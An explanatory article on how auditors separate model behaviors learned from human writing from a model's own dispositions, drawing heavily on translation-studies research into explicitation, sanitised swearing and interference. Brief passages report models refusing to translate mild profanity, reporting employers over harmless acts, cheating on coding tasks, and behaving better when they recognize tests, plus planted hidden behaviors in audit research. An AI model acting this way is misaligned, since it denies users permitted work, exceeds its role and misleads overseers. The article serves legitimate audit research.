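# Telling inherited human patterns from a model's own dispositions in behavioral audits

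## What is a behavioral audit, and where can a pattern in a model come from?

A behavioral audit is a systematic test of what an AI model does across many situations. An auditor scores the model's conduct and reports the patterns that recur or give cause for concern. Many of these patterns resemble human behavior. They can come from the enormous quantities of human writing that language models learn from, but they can also come from a later step in making the model or from the audit itself.

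Suppose an auditor tests a model as a translator and reports that it adds explanations and softens insults. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found both kinds of behavior in language models' translations at a commercial translation company. One model translated "Al's was around the corner" into the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner", an example of explicitation (stating in a translation what the source left implicit). Another declined to translate a complaint about a file that would not open, because the complaint contained a swear word, and offered to translate a politer version.

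*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) measured softening on a larger scale, in paraphrase rather than translation. The study collected 23,347 English sentences containing slang, slurs and obscenities and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each one three times. The prompt did not mention tone. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample on a four-step scale from formal to taboo, without knowing which sentences were the originals. On average, paraphrases were 1.7 steps milder for taboo sentences and 0.87 steps milder for derogatory ones. The model refused outright only 232 of 70,041 requests, so a user would usually have received the milder sentence with no sign of the change.

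The auditor may conclude from a report like this that the model does these things when given similar prompts. Human translators also add explanations, and subtitlers often tone down swearing, a practice known as sanitisation, but this similarity does not show that the model learned either habit from them.

### How an automated audit works

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so auditors now use other models for much of the work. The AI company Anthropic released one tool for this, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of a situation worth testing. An auditor model makes a plan from the seed, invents a user and a setting, and holds a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation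 starts), make up software tools and fake their results, or roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, in which a conversation runs for at most 30 turns by default. The judge can score the conversation on 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). It gives each dimension a score from 1 to 10, with a written reason that cites particular messages. An audit of translation would need its own seeds and dimensions. For example, a researcher might write a seed in which the auditor poses as a film distributor who wants subtitles for a quarrel, and add a dimension for how much of the insult the subtitles preserve.

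Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results do not depend on any one developer.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target model on 181 seeds with two auditor models, then had three judge models score each of the 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. The average score depends on the share of seeds that give a model an occasion to misbehave, which Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary, so the averages are useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. The comparison includes no people, so a high sycophancy score doesn't show how much a person in the same position would flatter.

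The choice of seeds also limits what an audit can find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviors in models and set an investigating agent to look for them. The agent found a planted habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had transcripts from the first version of Petri, compared with 17 when it didn't. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them. To explain the worse result, Sheshadri and colleagues point to Petri's default seeds, which mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

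### How training gives a model its habits

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. The first, pretraining, uses a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty. This favors close prediction of the text, whether or not the text is true or polite. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions as though the document were an exam paper.

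Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through a mixture of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example conversations, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. People write some of these examples, and other models write the rest. In preference training, raters compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then use it in place of the raters. They also automate other rewards, for example by having a program check whether code runs or a model grade an answer's style.

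A finished model produces only probabilities for the next token. Decoding is the procedure that uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

### Where a flagged pattern can come from

Each stage can leave a pattern behind, and so can the task and the audit. The main possibilities are these:

- Human text in pretraining. Models sometimes produce insults and hate speech after harmless prompts, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, names toxic writing on the web as the likely reason.
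- Human-written example answers. Reference translations are often stiff and literal, and a model that practices on them translates stiffly too.
- The tastes of human raters. If raters prefer a courteous paraphrase to a faithful, vulgar one, the model becomes courteous, whether or not the raters write that way themselves.
- The output of other models. Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude write conversations in which an assistant flattered its users, and a Llama model that trained on them began to flatter.
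- Rules the developer intended. Developers train models to avoid harmful content, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes safety-tuned models that declined to translate toxic sentences. A model with extra tuning for translation declined less often.
- The training objective or decoding. A badly aimed reward can teach a mannerism that nobody wanted, and token-by-token decoding can fall into a loop, as when a model wrote the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") over and over.
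- Chance in training. Two runs that differ only in the random order of their examples can end in slightly different habits.
- The demands of the task. An Italian translation of "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" used three words for "get", and a human translator might well need as many.
- Artefacts of the audit. Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, refused to judge 4.97% of the translations in a test because the source texts contained swear words, according to *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024). An auditor who relied on such a judge would lose many of the cases that matter most in a study of softened insults.

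A single pattern may have several of these origins, such as a mix of rules and chance. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish normally but triggered a safety filter when translated into Czech. A developer presumably meant the filter to block dangerous content, but the difference between the two languages was probably accidental.

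A habit trained into one mode of a model can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to rewards used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally favored such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. Without the access to the rewards that OpenAI had, an outsider who saw a goblin in an ordinary chat could reasonably have blamed the fantasy novels in the pretraining text.

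Chance is harder to identify, because almost any further training changes a model slightly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drift by fine-tuning models on harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and geography. They attributed a failure to a dataset only when training on that dataset increased the failure by more than the harmless training changed it. Across 17 models and 32 datasets, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in misbehavior than the choice of model did. They measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to what a model does in open conversation, but the result is a good reason to look at the training data early.

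An auditor has to make sure that a pattern exists before looking for its origin. Vasileva and Sim built a detector that aligns a translation with its source and flags any run of two or more words with no counterpart. They tested it on 197 segments translated from English into Italian, 22 of which contained a genuine unwarranted addition. The detector caught 17 of these and raised 59 false alarms. Only 3 of the false alarms were explicitation in the strict sense. The others included ordinary freedom of wording and faulty alignments, such as those caused by the several Italian words for "get". Nearly all of the 76 flags were therefore something other than helpful explanations. The genuine additions were not always harmless. In one Dutch translation, the model had inserted North Korea into a sentence that named no country.

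The wording of a test can produce a pattern or hide one. When Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds to make them more realistic, several models took less unprompted initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had likely overlooked the temptation because the new seeds placed it later and among duller material. Models also recognize tests and may behave better in them, though how much this matters varies. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor genuine system prompts, tools and code. This raised a measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their coding tasks did not change significantly.

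Judge models have biases too. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Petri's judges are often built on the same underlying models as the targets and may share a bias toward certain styles of answer.

### Resemblance and descent

Once an audit has established a pattern, asking whether it is a human trait or a trait of the model combines two questions. The first is whether comparable people behave this way when given the same task. The second is whether the model behaves this way because it learned to from people. Resemblance alone doesn't settle the second question, since sharks and dolphins have similar outlines and neither got its shape from the other. The two answers can combine in four ways.

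| | The model learned it from people | The model has it for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparable people do it** | Stiff, literal translation, learned from human reference translations | Softened insults that result from a developer's safety rules, where a subtitler softens them to suit the audience |
| **Comparable people do not do it** | Reporting an employer for putting sugar in candy, after the pattern of stories about whistleblowers | Goblins in answers on unrelated subjects, the result of a misdirected reward |

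Only a pattern in the upper left cell is an inherited human regularity, meaning that people show it and the model learned it from what they wrote or preferred. The other three cells hold model-specific dispositions. Some of the examples have better evidence than others.

The explanation for overly literal translation has the best support, because researchers changed the suspected cause, unnatural training translations, and measured the effect. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark unnatural passages in a sample of widely used training translations. More than a fifth of the text sounded unnatural in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the training translations and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the result. The experts ranked output from three versions of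 the model, with 1 as the best rank. For English–Chinese, the version trained on polished translations averaged 1.4, and the version trained on the originals averaged 2.3. A third version, trained on GPT-4's own direct translations, averaged 2.2, so GPT-4's involvement alone does not explain the gain. The study does not establish how much pretraining and reinforcement learning add.

It is easier to show that models soften insults as people do than to show why. *Netflix versus Google Translate* (Alshalan, Farghal and Haider, 2025) compared Arabic versions of 110 scatological expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The Netflix subtitles understated 58% of them and Google Translate 91%. This is amplification, in which a machine shows the same tendency as people but more strongly. The 91% could come from euphemisms in the training translations or from a developer's wish to keep the product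 clean. Ferrara and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause in GPT-4o-mini, but they tested only the finished model, so its place in the table is a plausible guess.

How closely a model's output resembles human work also depends on which people and texts are compared. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* found that, for two films, professionals mostly deleted swear words while ChatGPT mostly kept them. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* found the reverse for an Egyptian novel, where the models weakened expressions that the human translator had preserved, though the sample was very small.

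In an experiment with Petri, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and left evidence of wrongdoing among the companies' documents. Some models tried to report their employer even when the scenario made clear that the deed was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that narrative patterns may influence the models. People wrote those narratives, but stories are a poor record of what employees do on a normal working day, so a model can learn from human writing to do what few humans would. The researchers varied the scenario and found, for instance, that models reported less often when given less autonomy. They did not vary the training, so the influence of narratives remains a hypothesis.

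An auditor cannot always tell from a model's behavior where a pattern came from. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show 14 behaviors, including flattery. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. Both methods worked, so an auditor who saw only the flattery could not tell which kind of training had produced it.

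What an auditor can learn therefore depends on access. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from access to a model's weights or training data. With black-box access and a suitable group of translators, an auditor can find out whether people soften insults as the model does. To find out why the model does it, the auditor needs evidence from its training: an earlier version of the model, the data, or a chance to train it differently.

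## What do human translators do systematically?

Researchers had measured much of what human translators do long before there were language models to compare them with. Since the 1990s they have collected millions of words of translations, counted features such as connectives, rare words and swearing, and named the tendencies they found. An auditor who finds one of these tendencies in a model can check whether human translators show it too, though the answer usually depends on the languages, the kind of text and the translators.

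Researchers compare translations either with their source texts, using a parallel corpus, or with texts of the same kind originally written in the target language, using a comparable corpus. The first comparison shows what translators changed, and the second shows how translated writing differs from ordinary writing. The two can give different results. For example, a translator might trim a wordy German report a little, but the English version could still be wordier than reports originally written in English.

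Many of these tendencies became prominent because Mona Baker, a translation scholar, proposed in 1993 that some of them are universal. *Translation Universals*, Laviosa and Liu's history of the idea, quotes her definition of universals as features "which typically occur in translated text rather than original utterances" and which do not result from interference between two particular languages. On this view, translating itself produces these features, whichever languages are involved. Baker listed six candidates. Translations would be more explicit, simpler and less ambiguous, and more conventional. They would also avoid repetitions found in the source, exaggerate typical features of the target language, and use some words unusually often or rarely. Most of these ideas came from earlier scholars who had compared small numbers of texts by hand, and Baker urged researchers to test them by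 computer on comparable corpora.

Gideon Toury introduced the term "universals" in a 1980 book but later stopped using it. He preferred "laws", by which he meant probabilities that depend on circumstances, such as the translator's experience or the standing of translated literature in a culture. Laws of this kind are closer to what an auditor needs than universals are.

### Explicitation

In explicitation, translators spell out what the source left implicit, sometimes with a single added word. For example, a translator might render "It was raining. We stayed in" as "It was raining, so we stayed in". Shoshana Blum-Kulka turned this observation into a hypothesis in 1986. Translators have to interpret a text before they can reword it, and Blum-Kulka argued that some of this interpretation appears in the translation as extra links between sentences, beyond what the grammar of the two languages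 requires.

In 2000, Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker tested whether translators lean towards explicitness by studying the optional "that", a word few writers think about. English allows both "She said he was ill" and "She said that he was ill", and translators who favour explicitness should choose the second form more often than other writers do. Olohan and Baker compared fiction and biography in the Translational English Corpus, a collection of translations from many languages, with original imaginative writing from the British National Corpus. According to the counts reprinted in Olohan's *Leave it out!*, translators included "that" after all forms of "say" combined in 50% of cases and original authors in 24%. For "tell", the figures were 63% and 41%.

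Olohan then extended the comparison to other optional words, using about six million words each of translated and original writing. Translators included "that" after "promise" 68% of the time, and original authors did so 34% of the time. The phrase "in order to", which a writer can nearly always shorten to "to", occurred 1,225 times in the translations and 250 times in the originals.

Olohan thinks translators may make text more explicit subconsciously. A translator who adds "a city in northern Italy" after "Bergamo", however, has decided that the reader needs help. Researchers call both explicitation, so an auditor who flags a model for it should specify which kind.

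The choice of books may also explain part of the gap. Olohan notes that writers who leave out "that" tend to use contractions, "I" and "you" more often, and the original texts also had more of these. "I'll" occurred 4,267 times in the original texts and 1,807 times in the translations. If the original books were more conversational, some of the missing "thats" would have nothing to do with translation.

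Parallel corpora avoid this problem because they compare each translation with its own source. Laviosa and Liu describe a 1998 study by Linn Øverås of fiction translated between English and Norwegian. In both directions, translators made connections more explicit more often than less explicit. If this happened only because one language required more explicit wording, translators working into the other language should have shown the reverse pattern. The languages still made some difference, since the translations into Norwegian were more explicit than those into English.

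### Simplification

Simplification is the use of plainer words or sentence structures in a translation than in original writing in the same language. A translator might write "The doctor read the letter" where an English novelist would have written "The physician perused the letter". Sara Laviosa built the English Comparable Corpus, two million words of newspaper articles and narrative prose, to look for simplification across many texts.

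*Core Patterns of Lexical Use in a Comparable Corpus* (Laviosa, 1998) covers the narrative half of the corpus, comparing 14 translated books with samples from 18 books by English-language authors. Lexical density, the percentage of words that carry content (such as nouns and most verbs) rather than grammatical function (such as "the" and "of"), was 52.9% in the translations and 55.0% in the originals. The most common words also made up more of the translated text, at 56.2% compared with 51.6% in the originals. The differences are modest, but Laviosa had found the same ones in translated articles from *The Guardian* and *The European*, and so proposed that they might be typical of translated English in general.

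The pattern for sentence length, however, reversed between newspapers and narrative. Translated newspaper articles had shorter sentences than original ones, and Laviosa predicted the same for narrative, but the translated books averaged 24.1 words per sentence and the originals 15.6. Three books accounted for much of the difference, one by the Austrian novelist Thomas Bernhard and two by the Portuguese novelist José Saramago, whose *The Stone Raft* averages almost 53 words per sentence in English. Without them the translated average fell to 18.6, still significantly higher than the original one. Laviosa suggested that sentence length in fiction may be especially sensitive to the source language and the author's style. Nearly nine-tenths of the translated narrative came from Romance languages, so the corpus could not show how far the result would hold for other source languages.

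The measures also give conflicting results in Chinese. *Decoding the digital* (Afzaal, Huang and El-Dakhs, 2025) compared 137 articles translated from English for a Chinese computing magazine with 588 written in Chinese for the same magazine by computing specialists. The translated sentences were shorter, averaging 42 characters against 54, and had fewer content words for each grammatical word, as Laviosa found in English. But the translations had more varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 41% of the text in stretches of 1,000 words, against 38% in the articles written in Chinese. The translators were professors and doctoral students in computing, who may write differently from people who translate for a living.

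An auditor who reports that a model "simplifies" has to say which measure they used. A model that shortened sentences would resemble human translators of newspapers but not translators of novels.

### Levelling out

Baker also suggested that translations resemble one another more than original texts do. This tendency, known as levelling out, is visible only across a collection of texts. For example, the average sentence length of an article might range from 10 to 40 words in a set of originals but only from 20 to 30 in a set of translations.

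Laviosa tested this with variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Translated newspaper articles varied less in lexical density than original articles did, while translated narrative varied slightly more than original narrative, with a variance of 2.6 against 1.9. Translated narrative also varied far more in sentence length, 137.6 against 3.6, but most of that difference disappeared when the Bernhard and Saramago books were excluded.

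In the Chinese computing articles, the translations varied only about half as much as the originals in sentence length, but more than the originals in their share of pronouns. Of the tendencies Baker named, this one has the least support in these studies.

### Normalization

Normalization is making a translation more conventional than its source, or than comparable original writing. Kenny (1998), in *Creatures of Habit?*, describes a translator who resisted it. In Lesley Glaister's novel *Digging to Australia*, a character gives "a brief three-cornered glance". The German editor wanted something more ordinary, like a furtive look from the corner of the eye. The translator, Hans-Christian Oeser, insisted on *Dreiecksblick*, "triangular glance", because he felt an odd English phrase deserved an equally odd German one. Kenny searched about fifty million words of English and found no other three-cornered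 glance, which supported Oeser's view that the original phrase was unusual.

Oeser won, but editors often change or cut such phrases. A published translation is partly the work of editors and publishers, so a count from published books measures their habits along with the translator's.

For *Lexis and creativity in translation*, Kenny (2001) assembled a parallel corpus of about two million words, made up of German literary texts and their English translations, to find out how often normalization happens. Kenny used word lists to find possible coinages, words that occurred only once in the corpus, and checked how the translators had handled them. The study also traced unusual combinations of ordinary words. According to Laviosa and Liu, the translators normalized 44% of the creative single words and 16% of the creative combinations. Most of the creative language therefore survived. German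 writers can build new words by joining old ones, which often can't be done in English, and this may help to explain why translators normalized the coinages more often.

Normalization can appear even under strong opposing influence from the source language. Laviosa and Liu cite a 2011 study by Silvia Bernardini and Adriano Ferraresi of computing texts in Italian. Although the translators had English terms in front of them, they used fewer English loanwords than Italian authors writing about computers.

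### Sanitisation

Sanitisation includes any softening of offensive, sexual or otherwise charged wording, not just swearwords. Kenny's 1998 example comes from the autobiography of Gerry Conlon, who recalls stealing his uncle's giro and betting the money on a dog. In British English of the time, a giro was a welfare cheque, so Conlon was robbing a relative who could hardly afford it. In the German version, he takes a chequebook and writes himself a large cheque, which makes the uncle seem better off. The translators probably misunderstood "giro", so this is a doubtful case of sanitisation. Kenny offered it to illustrate a hypothesis and gave no frequency counts.

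Researchers have since counted swearwords in subtitles. *The Subtitling Strategies Adopted to Render the Four-Letter Words* (Moreau, 2024) examines the French subtitles of the first season of the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black*. The English dialogue contains 1,226 swearwords and the French subtitles 732, a net loss of 40%. Netflix tells its French subtitlers never to censor dialogue, so squeamishness alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

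Moreau's closer analysis of 338 uses of "fuck", "shit" and their variants suggests that grammar and space affect whether subtitlers keep a swearword. As exclamations, both words have short French equivalents, and the subtitlers kept a swearword in 62 of 76 cases. French has no natural counterpart for the adverb "fucking", and they kept a matching swearword in only 4 of 72 cases. "She's fucking dangerous!" became "Elle est dangereuse !" Sometimes they moved the vulgarity to another part of the line. Across all 338 cases, they kept an equivalent swearword in 27%, left the word out in 25%, and mostly used a milder or neutral expression in the rest.

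The pattern is similar in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. Díaz-Pérez, in *Translating swear words from English into Galician in film subtitles*, found that the subtitles used a swearword for 125 of 231 uses of the same two words in 24 films. The Galician swearwords were also often milder. The most common form in English was "fucking", while the most common swearword in Galician was *merda*, the equivalent of "shit".

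Arabic subtitles tone down swearing even more. Abu-Rayyash, Haider and Al-Adwan (2023), in *Strategies of translating swear words into Arabic*, examined how Netflix subtitles handled 1,564 swearwords from forty English-language films. The subtitlers left out 66% of them in dramas, 61% in action films, 52% in biographical films and 40% in science fiction. By the paper's classification, they softened all the rest or replaced them with words that are not swearwords.

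*Strategies for subtitling the s-word in Hollywood films into Arabic* sorted subtitles from ninety films differently. Subtitlers most often replaced the word with an expression from their own culture, and next most often reformulated the wording. A cultural substitute may be milder than the original or just as strong, so these results are hard to compare with the Netflix percentages. An auditor who uses one of these rates also has to use the definitions behind it.

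### Interference

Interference is the presence of the source language's wording or grammar in a translation. A translator working from Spanish might write "the house of my brother" for *la casa de mi hermano*, where an English author would more likely write "my brother's house". The longer phrase is grammatical, and a reader might not notice a single one, but a text full of such phrases sounds foreign.

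Toury made interference from the source text one of his two laws of translation. Laviosa and Liu explain that it includes both departures from normal usage and the overuse of forms that the target language allows. Toury expected experienced translators to show less interference, and readers to tolerate more of it in translations from a prestigious language.

Chinese writers often leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious, while English writers usually have to include it. In the articles that Afzaal and colleagues studied, pronouns made up 3.2% of the words in Chinese translations from English and 1.2% in original Chinese. This was the largest difference in the study relative to the normal spread. Similarly, Laviosa and Liu report that the preposition *av* ("of" or "by") is significantly more frequent in Swedish stories translated from English than in stories by Swedish authors.

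Toury's other law, the law of growing standardization, corresponds closely to normalization. It predicts that translators will smooth out odd features of the source, whereas the law of interference predicts that they will carry them over. Unless researchers specify in advance when each law should apply, the two together would fit almost any result.

### Under-used words

Some words are missing from translations because nothing in the source prompts them. Finnish has a verb, *ehtiä*, that means "to have enough time to do something". A Finn who had no time to eat would naturally say "En ehtinyt syödä". A translator who starts from "I didn't have time to eat" sees the words "have" and "time", and may well produce a correct but longer sentence from their Finnish equivalents.

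Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit proposed the unique items hypothesis, which holds that translators generally under-use items in the target language that have no direct equivalent in the source language. Tirkkonen-Condit tested it on academic writing and fiction in the Corpus of Translated Finnish, using verbs like *ehtiä* and two endings, *-kin* and *-han*, that Finns attach to words to add emphasis or the sense of "too". Laviosa and Liu report that both the verbs and the endings were rarer in translations than in comparable Finnish originals.

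Two other Finnish studies they describe add to the evidence. Anna Mauranen found that translations heavily under-used *toisaalta*, roughly "on the other hand", whatever the source language or genre. Sari Eskola studied several compact grammatical constructions in translations from English and Russian. Translators under-used the one with no straightforward equivalent in either language but over-used those that have one, so a general dislike of compact grammar is unlikely to explain the under-use.

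Nobody can spot this tendency by reading one translation, since every sentence in it may be good Finnish. It emerges only when someone compares translations with original Finnish writing and counts what is missing. An audit that scores transcripts one at a time would miss the same pattern in a model.

### Recognizing translations by computer

In 2006, Marco Baroni and Silvia Bernardini tested whether a program could tell translations from original writing. They trained it on labelled examples of both from an Italian geopolitics magazine, then tested it on articles it had not seen. Their best system was right 86.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ten people given the same task, five of them professional translators, did worse on average. The program's most useful cues included grammatical words, personal pronouns and adverbs, which readers tend to pass over.

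In *On the Features of Translationese* (2015), Vered Volansky, Noam Ordan and Shuly Wintner used classifiers to compare these tendencies. Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. They divided European Parliament speeches, some originally in English and some translated into English from ten other languages, into passages of about 2,000 words. They then trained a separate classifier on each kind of feature, so that its accuracy would indicate how well that kind of feature distinguishes translations from originals.

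Sequences of three parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, correctly identified about 98% of passages as translated or original. Volansky, Ordan and Wintner treat these sequences as signs of interference, because the grammar of the source language influences them. Connectives such as "therefore" and "moreover", a sign of explicitation, identified about 81% correctly. Lexical density, one of Laviosa's core patterns, identified about 53%, barely better than chance. A small average difference between two large collections can be real and still be almost useless for telling whether a given passage is a translation.

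Afzaal and colleagues plotted their Chinese articles on a two-dimensional chart and saw no clear boundary between translations and originals. The translations clustered towards one corner, but many fell among the originals. This is consistent with the classifier results, because the chart condensed a handful of averages for each article, and the method behind it finds the main ways articles vary without using the labels to separate translations from originals.

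High accuracy also does not show which of the tendencies is present. A program can recognize translations from English by their extra pronouns even if the translators never simplified or explained anything.

### How firm is each tendency?

Jia, Afzaal and Naqvi (2022), in *Myth or reality?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that several of the proposed universals hold only for particular types of translation. They also stressed how few language pairs researchers had tested. Most early work concerned European languages, many of them closely related, and any corpus is far less varied than translation as a whole.

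Explicitation has recurred more widely than most proposed translation patterns. Vilma Pápai found it in Hungarian translations, compared with both their English sources and original Hungarian writing. Richard Xiao and Guanrong Dai found it in Chinese, which is a stronger test because Chinese and English are unrelated. But its size varies. Laviosa and Liu cite Juliane House's observation that German translations of popular science show it more than translations of economic texts do. They also describe a comparison of 12 professional and 12 trainee interpreters working between Chinese and English, in which the professionals made more things explicit. Studying only the trainees would therefore have underestimated how much professionals do this.

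Support for simplification depends on the measure. Xiao and other colleagues found Laviosa's patterns of word choice in translated Chinese too, but the evidence from interpreting is inconsistent. In one set of speeches in English, Italian and Spanish, lexical density was lower only in interpreting from Spanish into the other two languages. Even within translated English, sentences are not consistently shorter or longer, and vocabulary in the Chinese computing articles was more varied, the opposite of what simplification predicts.

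Normalization is less dependable still. Xiao and Dai did not find it in Chinese, and even in Kenny's data, translators usually preserved creative language. House argues that no translation tendency can be universal, because translation always involves a particular pair of languages, and a tendency found in one direction may not appear in the other.

Interference probably occurs in every language pair, but its form differs between pairs, so an overall rate would mean little. The evidence so far supports the under-use of unique items. Kirsten Malmkjær considers it the best candidate for a true universal, and studies of Swedish and Danish agree with the Finnish ones, though this is still a small group of languages.

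Subtitlers working into French, Galician and Arabic repeatedly soften swearwords. In dubbing, where actors re-record the dialogue, Italian versions of English-language series often tone the swearing down too, but researchers have found that Spanish versions tend to make the dialogue more vulgar. Italian and Spanish are related languages, and the two audiences watch much the same programs, so neither the source nor the distance between languages can account for the difference. Researchers have suggested that Italian audiences are less tolerant of swearing, but counts alone cannot settle this or several other disputes about causes.

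An auditor who wants to know whether a model behaves like human translators needs a human rate for the same language pair, genre and kind of translator. Suppose a model that writes subtitles leaves out half of the swearwords. Netflix's Arabic subtitlers left out 66% in dramas and 40% in science fiction, so in Arabic the model would fall within the human range. The French subtitles of *Orange Is the New Black* left out 25% of the words Moreau analyzed, so there the model would leave out twice as many as the human subtitlers did.

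## How did translation researchers separate one cause from another?

Matching a human rate doesn't explain why a model shows a pattern. Translation researchers had the same problem when studying only people. By 2000 they knew that translators into English use the optional "that" more often than other authors do, and they have disagreed about why ever since. To settle such disputes, they compared translations with several other kinds of text. Each comparison ruled out some explanations but not others.

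### Translations and original writing

Olohan and Baker's comparable corpus ruled out the simplest explanation, that everyone who writes English fiction uses "that" as often as translators do. Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, argues that at least two explanations besides subconscious explicitation still fit the same figures.

One explanation is interference. French and Italian writers have to include their equivalent of "that" after a verb like "say", so a translator who follows a French sentence closely will write "that" in English. Olohan and Baker studied translations from many languages but did not report which ones. If most of those languages require the word, interference could account for much of the gap. The other explanation is normalization. Including "that" is slightly more formal than leaving it out, and translators who prefer safe, formal English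 would include it without meaning to clarify anything.

Becher illustrates the danger with an example from a statistics textbook. In the Second World War, bombers hit their targets more accurately when more enemy fighters opposed them. Clear weather accounted for both, because it let the fighters see the bombers and the bomber crews see their targets.

The translation theorist Andrew Chesterman called a regular difference between translations and their sources an S-universal, and one between translations and original writing in the target language a T-universal. The surplus of "that" is evidence only for a T-universal, because a translator could produce it by turning every French *que* into "that", which makes nothing more explicit than it was in French.

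### Translations and their sources

Researchers can use a parallel corpus to check whether the source already contained the feature. Kenny did this in 2005 for German fiction translated into English, using about a million words in each language. German also has an optional "that", *dass*. According to Becher's account of the study, translators had added "that" in 51% of the English sentences where it followed "say". In 21% of the sentences with "say" and no "that", the German had contained *dass*. Kenny concluded that translators tended towards explicitation.

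Becher objects that both percentages are calculated from the English sentences. To find out what translators do with *dass*, researchers have to start from the German. Kenny's figures are enough for a rough calculation. "That" appeared in 42% of all the cases, so in every 100 sentences translators added it about 21 times and dropped it about 12 times. But about twice as many German sentences lacked *dass* as had it, which gave translators twice as many chances to add "that" as to drop it. They added it in about 32% of the sentences without *dass* and dropped it in about 37% of those with *dass*, so the tendency towards explicitation disappears when measured this way.

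Counting additions but not omissions is a similar mistake. In a 2004 pilot study, Chen examined English books on popular science and computing that each had two Chinese translations, one published in Taiwan and one in mainland China. Translators had added 42% of the connectives Chen checked in the Taiwanese versions and 29% in the mainland ones. Chen did not count the English connectives they had removed, so they could have removed more than they added.

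Chen also found that the Taiwanese translations contained 12% more of ten common connectives than original Chinese texts did, and the mainland translations 6% more. English uses connectives more freely than Chinese, so interference could explain surpluses this small. But the Taiwanese and mainland versions of each book had the same English source, so the source cannot explain why the Taiwanese versions had more added connectives. The difference must have come from the translators, the publishers or the conventions of the two markets.

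### Translation in both directions

If German writers normally use more connectives than English writers do, translators into German would add connectives and translators into English would remove them. If this difference between the languages were the only cause, the numbers of additions and removals should be about equal. Kinga Klaudy, a Hungarian translation scholar, proposed the asymmetry hypothesis, which holds that additions in one direction are often not balanced by removals in the other, because translators who have a choice prefer the more explicit wording.

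Becher reports three studies that allow a test. Øverås studied fiction translated between English and Norwegian, with 1,000 sentences in each direction. Denturck looked at words for "because" and similar connectives in literary translations between Dutch and French. Becher's own study used letters to shareholders and company mission statements, with about 21,000 words of original text in each language.

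| Feature and direction | Changes to more explicit wording | Changes to less explicit wording in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| All optional changes, English to Norwegian | 347 | 76 |
| All optional changes, Norwegian to English | 248 | 149 |
| Causal connectives, French to Dutch | 33.5% | 22.5% |
| Causal connectives, Dutch to French | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Connectives, English to German | 139 | 64 |
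| Connectives, German to English | 79 | 44 |
| Adverbs, English to German | 40 | 41 |
| Adverbs, German to English | 15 | 11 |

Most rows, but not all, show the imbalance that Klaudy predicted. Translators into German added adverbs such as *wieder* ("again") about as often as translators into English removed them, so the difference between the languages is enough to explain both changes. The imbalance is reversed in translation from Dutch to French.

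The Norwegian figures are also less certain than they look. Øverås meant to exclude changes that the language required, but Becher found doubtful cases among the published examples. One translator had written "a Hobby cigarette" where the Norwegian had only "a Hobby", because English readers would not know the brand. Another had changed "St. Patrick is the greatest saint" to "is regarded as the greatest saint", which changes the meaning without making anything more explicit. Becher's own counts depend on one person's judgement of each change and were not tested for significance, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

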